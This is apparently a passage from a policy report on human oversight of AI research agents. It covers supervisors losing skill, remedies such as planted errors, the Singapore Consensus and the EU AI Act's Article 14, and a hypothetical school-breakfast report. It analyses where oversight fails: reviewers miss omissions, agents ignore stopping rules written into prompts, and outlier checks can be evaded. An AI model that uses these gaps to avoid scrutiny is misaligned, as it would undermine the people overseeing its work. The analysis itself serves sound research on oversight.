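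The case for a lasting loss of skill has several parts, some better supported than others. Knowing the subject clearly seems to help, since advanced programmers caught more defects than beginners did in the experiment on silent defects. Some evidence also suggests that people learn less when an AI does the work. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which students with coding agents did better on their initial tasks but understood the code less well. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on declining skills in several fields, and early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

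None of this evidence directly measures whether people get worse at supervising agents after months of doing it. Writing an essay is a different task from checking one, and brain connectivity is not a measure of accuracy. Other evidence, such as approval fatigue, concerns attention within a session, which may recover after a night's sleep. The paper also bases several of its points on the developer interviews. Samir Passi is an author of the paper, the interview study and the laboratory report, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

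The risk may be greatest for people who have not yet acquired the skills. An early-career biologist told Ai2 that they limited their use of AI while learning techniques they hoped to teach. According to EconoTimes, the study's researchers think automating a familiar procedure might save an expert time, while a trainee might benefit from doing it alone. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* describes an essay that raises the same concern about training and suggests that institutions may need specialists in validating AI work. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, these specialists would need to do their own research regularly to stay good at the job.

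### Remedies and their costs

Mitchell and colleagues propose six kinds of remedy and recommend using several together:

| Kind of remedy | Example | Main problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The supervisor records her own view before seeing the agent's | Adopting the agent's answer too readily |
| Design of decisions | She reviews a batch of related actions together | Too many separate requests |
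| Monitoring of oversight | Someone plants known errors and counts how many she catches | A decline that nobody notices |
| Training and practice | She regularly does the task without AI | Loss of skill |
| Workload | She takes breaks, rotates between tasks and works in shifts | Fatigue |
| Design of the role | Nobody who benefits from a result approves it | Pressure to approve |

Recording a view before reading the report suits research particularly well because it does not depend on the agent's account of its own work. The official could first write down what evidence would convince her that breakfasts improved attendance. If she knew to write "a comparison with schools that had no free breakfasts", she would notice if the report lacked one.

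Practice without AI uses up some of the time that agents save. If a task takes ten hours by hand and one hour with an agent, doing every tenth task by hand raises the average time per task from one hour to 1.9 hours. That is still less than a fifth of the original time, but managers who bought an agent to speed up the work may object to the increase.

Planted errors give the most direct evidence of whether oversight works, but only in large numbers. An employer would need about 80 planted errors before a suspected decline and 80 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a supervisor's catch rate from 80% to 60%. Someone who reviews two reports a week could not get through that many, though a large department might. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring supervisors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can lose its value once people work to satisfy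 it. They also note that users may dislike systems that stop them from relying too much on AI. They have not tested the six remedies together.

### Supervising less, or more selectively

Experienced users might check fewer things because they have learned which ones need checking. This is consistent with the Claude Code usage data, in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted more often. It is also consistent with the account of the developer who reads every line of important code but not of a prototype. Liao and colleagues found that, within the same scientific task, scientists followed up more often on requests that needed greater expertise.

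Mitchell and colleagues consider a related objection, that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that search engines return results for the user to evaluate, whereas agents take actions that the user must authorise while keeping track of a multi-step plan. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The first reply is weaker for research agents, whose searches mostly need no authorisation. But search engine users still decide for themselves what to look for next and when to stop, so they keep practising the judgement needed to supervise an agent.

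Selective checking works only if the supervisor chooses the right things to check. Suppose a supervisor who skims everything catches 20% of errors, while one who closely examines a fifth of the work catches 80% of the errors in that fifth. The selective supervisor catches more overall only if that fifth contains more than a quarter of all the errors. If she chose it at random, she would catch 16% of all errors on average, which is worse than skimming. If it contained half the errors, she would catch 40%.

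Developers sensibly checked the agent's work more closely when the stakes were high, but they also relied on the agent more when they did not know the subject and were least able to notice its mistakes. One developer released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that they "looked legit".

Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. This could mean a supervisor is losing concentration, but it could also mean she has become better at choosing what to read. Planted errors could help distinguish the two, as long as they included omissions as well as wrong figures. The official's department could, for example, use a report with its comparison schools removed.

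## What laws and expert guidance require of human oversight

The school official's department could, on its own initiative, plant errors to test its reviewers or schedule a review before an agent writes its conclusion. Other organisations might do so only if a law requires it or if official guidance leads their clients and regulators to expect it. Principle 10 of the 2026 Singapore Consensus is non-binding expert advice. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, will be binding from December 2027, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. An agent that only reads sources and writes reports will often fall outside that class.

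### Principle 10 of the Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers, government safety institutes and universities. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published it with a companion report that sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The tenth calls for humans to make decisions at defined intervention points, depending on the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action.

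Developers should build interfaces for supervising an agent and mechanisms that make it pause and ask for input. Deployers, the organisations that use the agent, should choose the mix of oversight methods that suits their work. The advice to deployers lists complexity rather than sensitivity as a reason to intervene. Complexity is the more useful criterion for research, because choosing which schools to compare is complex even if none of the data are sensitive.

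When an agent delegates to other agents, whoever runs the coordinating software should maintain "coherent oversight across the chain". For a research product with a lead agent and subagents, this responsibility would usually fall to the company operating the product. The principle does not define coherent oversight, but approving the lead agent's plan is presumably not enough if a subagent can later drop part of it. Under Principle 8, people should also be able to redirect an agent partway through a job without ending it. In the research system Anthropic described, even the lead agent could not redirect its subagents while they were working.

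Principle 10 also allows an agent more autonomy as it proves reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". Developers should base this on data about the agent's performance. The difficulty is that such data include only the errors somebody noticed. If reviewers find no serious error in *n* runs, and they detect a share *d* of the errors that occur, the 95% upper limit on the true error rate is roughly

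*u* = 3 / (*n* × *d*)

After 60 clean runs, the upper limit on the error rate is 5% if reviewers catch every error. It rises to about 9% if they catch errors as often as the participants who checked answers about ticket prices and similar questions (13 times in 24). If they notice only one omission in ten, half of the runs could be missing something important. An agent that never deletes a file but often stops searching too early could therefore be given considerable autonomy. Anthropic's published error rates for auto mode cover only harmful actions, so they don't measure this kind of early stopping.

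The safeguards in existing products that Bengio and colleagues describe also apply mostly to actions. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, asks for confirmation before steps with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. A research agent reading public web pages would rarely trigger any of these safeguards.

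Governments have also issued guidance on agents. Bengio and colleagues report that the framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) lists four occasions for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and user-defined boundaries. A framework from TC260, a Chinese standards committee, calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" in highly autonomous operations. Bengio and colleagues also cite two documents from May 2026: *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by cybersecurity agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, and an opinion from China's internet regulator on standardising the use of agents.

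### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires providers, the companies that put high-risk systems on the market, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which has the text as amended in July 2026, lists what the people in charge must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected behaviour;
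- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Providers must either build measures for human oversight into the system or identify measures for the deployer to take. These measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

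An official could have all five of these abilities and still approve the breakfast report after a minute's reading. The article requires people to verify a result only for systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. For those systems, two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. If two reviewers each missed 11 of 24 wrong answers, and their misses were independent, both would miss a given wrong answer only about 21% of the time. But their misses are unlikely to be independent when the error is an omission, since two people reading the same report could easily both fail to think of the schools it left out.

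The clause on automation bias has a similar weakness. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, points out that awareness is hard to enforce and argues that the law concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A supervisor who knows about automation bias but has only five minutes per report may still have no time to look for what is missing.

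Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The table gives the current dates for the parts of the Act that matter most here.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Support for staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
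| Labels on some published AI text (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Human oversight of systems with listed high-risk uses (Article 14) | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight of high-risk systems in regulated products (Article 14) | 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Developers replace the models inside research agents every few months, so whether a high-risk agent stays exempt will largely depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

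### Which research agents fall outside Article 14

A system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk. *Annex III*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, public benefits, law enforcement and the courts. General research and report writing are not on the list. The education entries cover admissions, assessing learning and monitoring tests, so they do not include a study of breakfasts and attendance. An agent that decided which pupils qualified for free breakfasts might be high-risk, because the list includes judging people's eligibility for essential public benefits.

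In some of the listed areas, choosing the evidence is enough to make a system high-risk. The European Commission gives the example of a high-risk tool that analyses the facts of a case, finds relevant precedents for a judge and suggests how they apply. A tool that only searches a database by keyword or area of law is not high-risk. The Commission thus recognises that selecting the precedents influences the judgment. The rules are lighter for checking for omissions that such a selection might cause. A tool that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and points out questions the draft has not addressed would usually be exempt, provided that it does not suggest the answers.

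Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider also could not escape the high-risk class merely by adding a human reviewer, because the Act treats human oversight as a duty for systems in that class. The provider also could not escape it by splitting the work among several agents and claiming that each performs only a preparatory task. If the agents' linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose, the Commission would assess them as one system.

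The draft guidelines may class more research agents as high-risk than the list suggests. Under the draft's general principles, the European Commission would treat a product as high-risk if the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promotes them. Whether a commercial research agent must satisfy Article 14 could therefore depend partly on its marketing. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the final version was due by the end of 2026.

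The Act also exempts AI systems built and put into use only for scientific research and development, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. This would exempt an agent that a university built only to study fruit flies, but not the Claude Code agent that the fly laboratory used, because Anthropic sells it for general programming. Recital 25, an explanatory passage in the Act (available on artificialintelligenceact.eu), confirms that other AI systems remain covered when people use them for research. But a covered system is not necessarily high-risk, so a scientist using a general agent for ordinary research may have no more protection under Article 14 than one using an exempt agent.

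The recital also expects all research to follow recognised ethical and professional standards, which leaves much to scientific institutions. Most of the journals that Yongyuan He and Yi Bu studied had a policy on AI use. But a policy that only requires authors to disclose their use of an agent would not reveal an incomplete search, and even the traces that Luo and colleagues want journals to require might not reveal one.

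### Testing the rules on the breakfast report

Suppose the school official works in an EU country and her agent stops before looking at schools without free breakfasts. The agent only reads public sources and analyses a copy of public data, so a rule that requires her approval for risky or irreversible actions never applies.

The harm comes later, if the district relies on the report and extends free breakfasts to every school, hoping to raise attendance. It could not get back the money it spent. A test applied to each of the agent's actions does not cover that decision, because the district makes it.

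| Provision | When it would apply | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of irreversible actions (Principle 10 and IMDA) | Never, in this run | Nothing |
| Approval of high-stakes decisions (IMDA) | If the deployer counts the agent's conclusion as such a decision | Bring in a person before the agent reports |
| Approval after outlier behaviour (IMDA) | If the run is unusual in a way that software can detect | Bring in a person during the run |
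| Approval at a boundary the user has defined (IMDA) | If the official sets one | Make the agent wait for her |
| Flags on consequential choices (Principle 9) | If the deployer includes the choice of comparison | Show her that choice as the agent makes it |
| Article 14 | If the product is high-risk because of its broad purpose | Let her question, override or stop the agent |
| Article 4 | Always | Give her some support in learning about AI |
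| Article 50 | If the district publishes the text without human review | Add a label |

The rule on outlier behaviour could catch an agent that stops after five searches when a typical run makes 80. Software can count searches without understanding the question. But the rule would also call in the official for easy questions that need only five searches, and it would miss an agent that made 80 searches about school meals and none about the other schools.

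A user-defined boundary is more promising, because it works even if the agent detects no problem. The official could require the agent to stop after collecting its evidence and wait for her permission to write the conclusion. The harness would have to enforce this, since agents do not reliably follow stopping rules in a prompt. She would still have to notice that the other schools were missing, and she might not think to set the boundary. A deployer could set it for her whenever a report will inform an expensive decision. This would apply Principle 10's risk test to how the report is used instead of to each search.

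The EU rules that already apply would require less. Article 4 requires the district to take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, taking into account what they know and how they will use the system. The district does not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Good training could teach the official to ask what an agent left out, but a short course on writing prompts might also satisfy the rule.

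The European Commission explains that Article 50 requires deployers to tell people when a published text on a matter of public interest comes from AI and has had no human review or editorial control. A public report on school breakfasts would probably qualify. Parents would learn from the label that AI wrote the report, but not that it ignored the other schools. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, no label is needed if the text has undergone "human review or editorial control" and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. A district official who read the report, found it convincing and took responsibility for it could publish the same misleading conclusion without the label.
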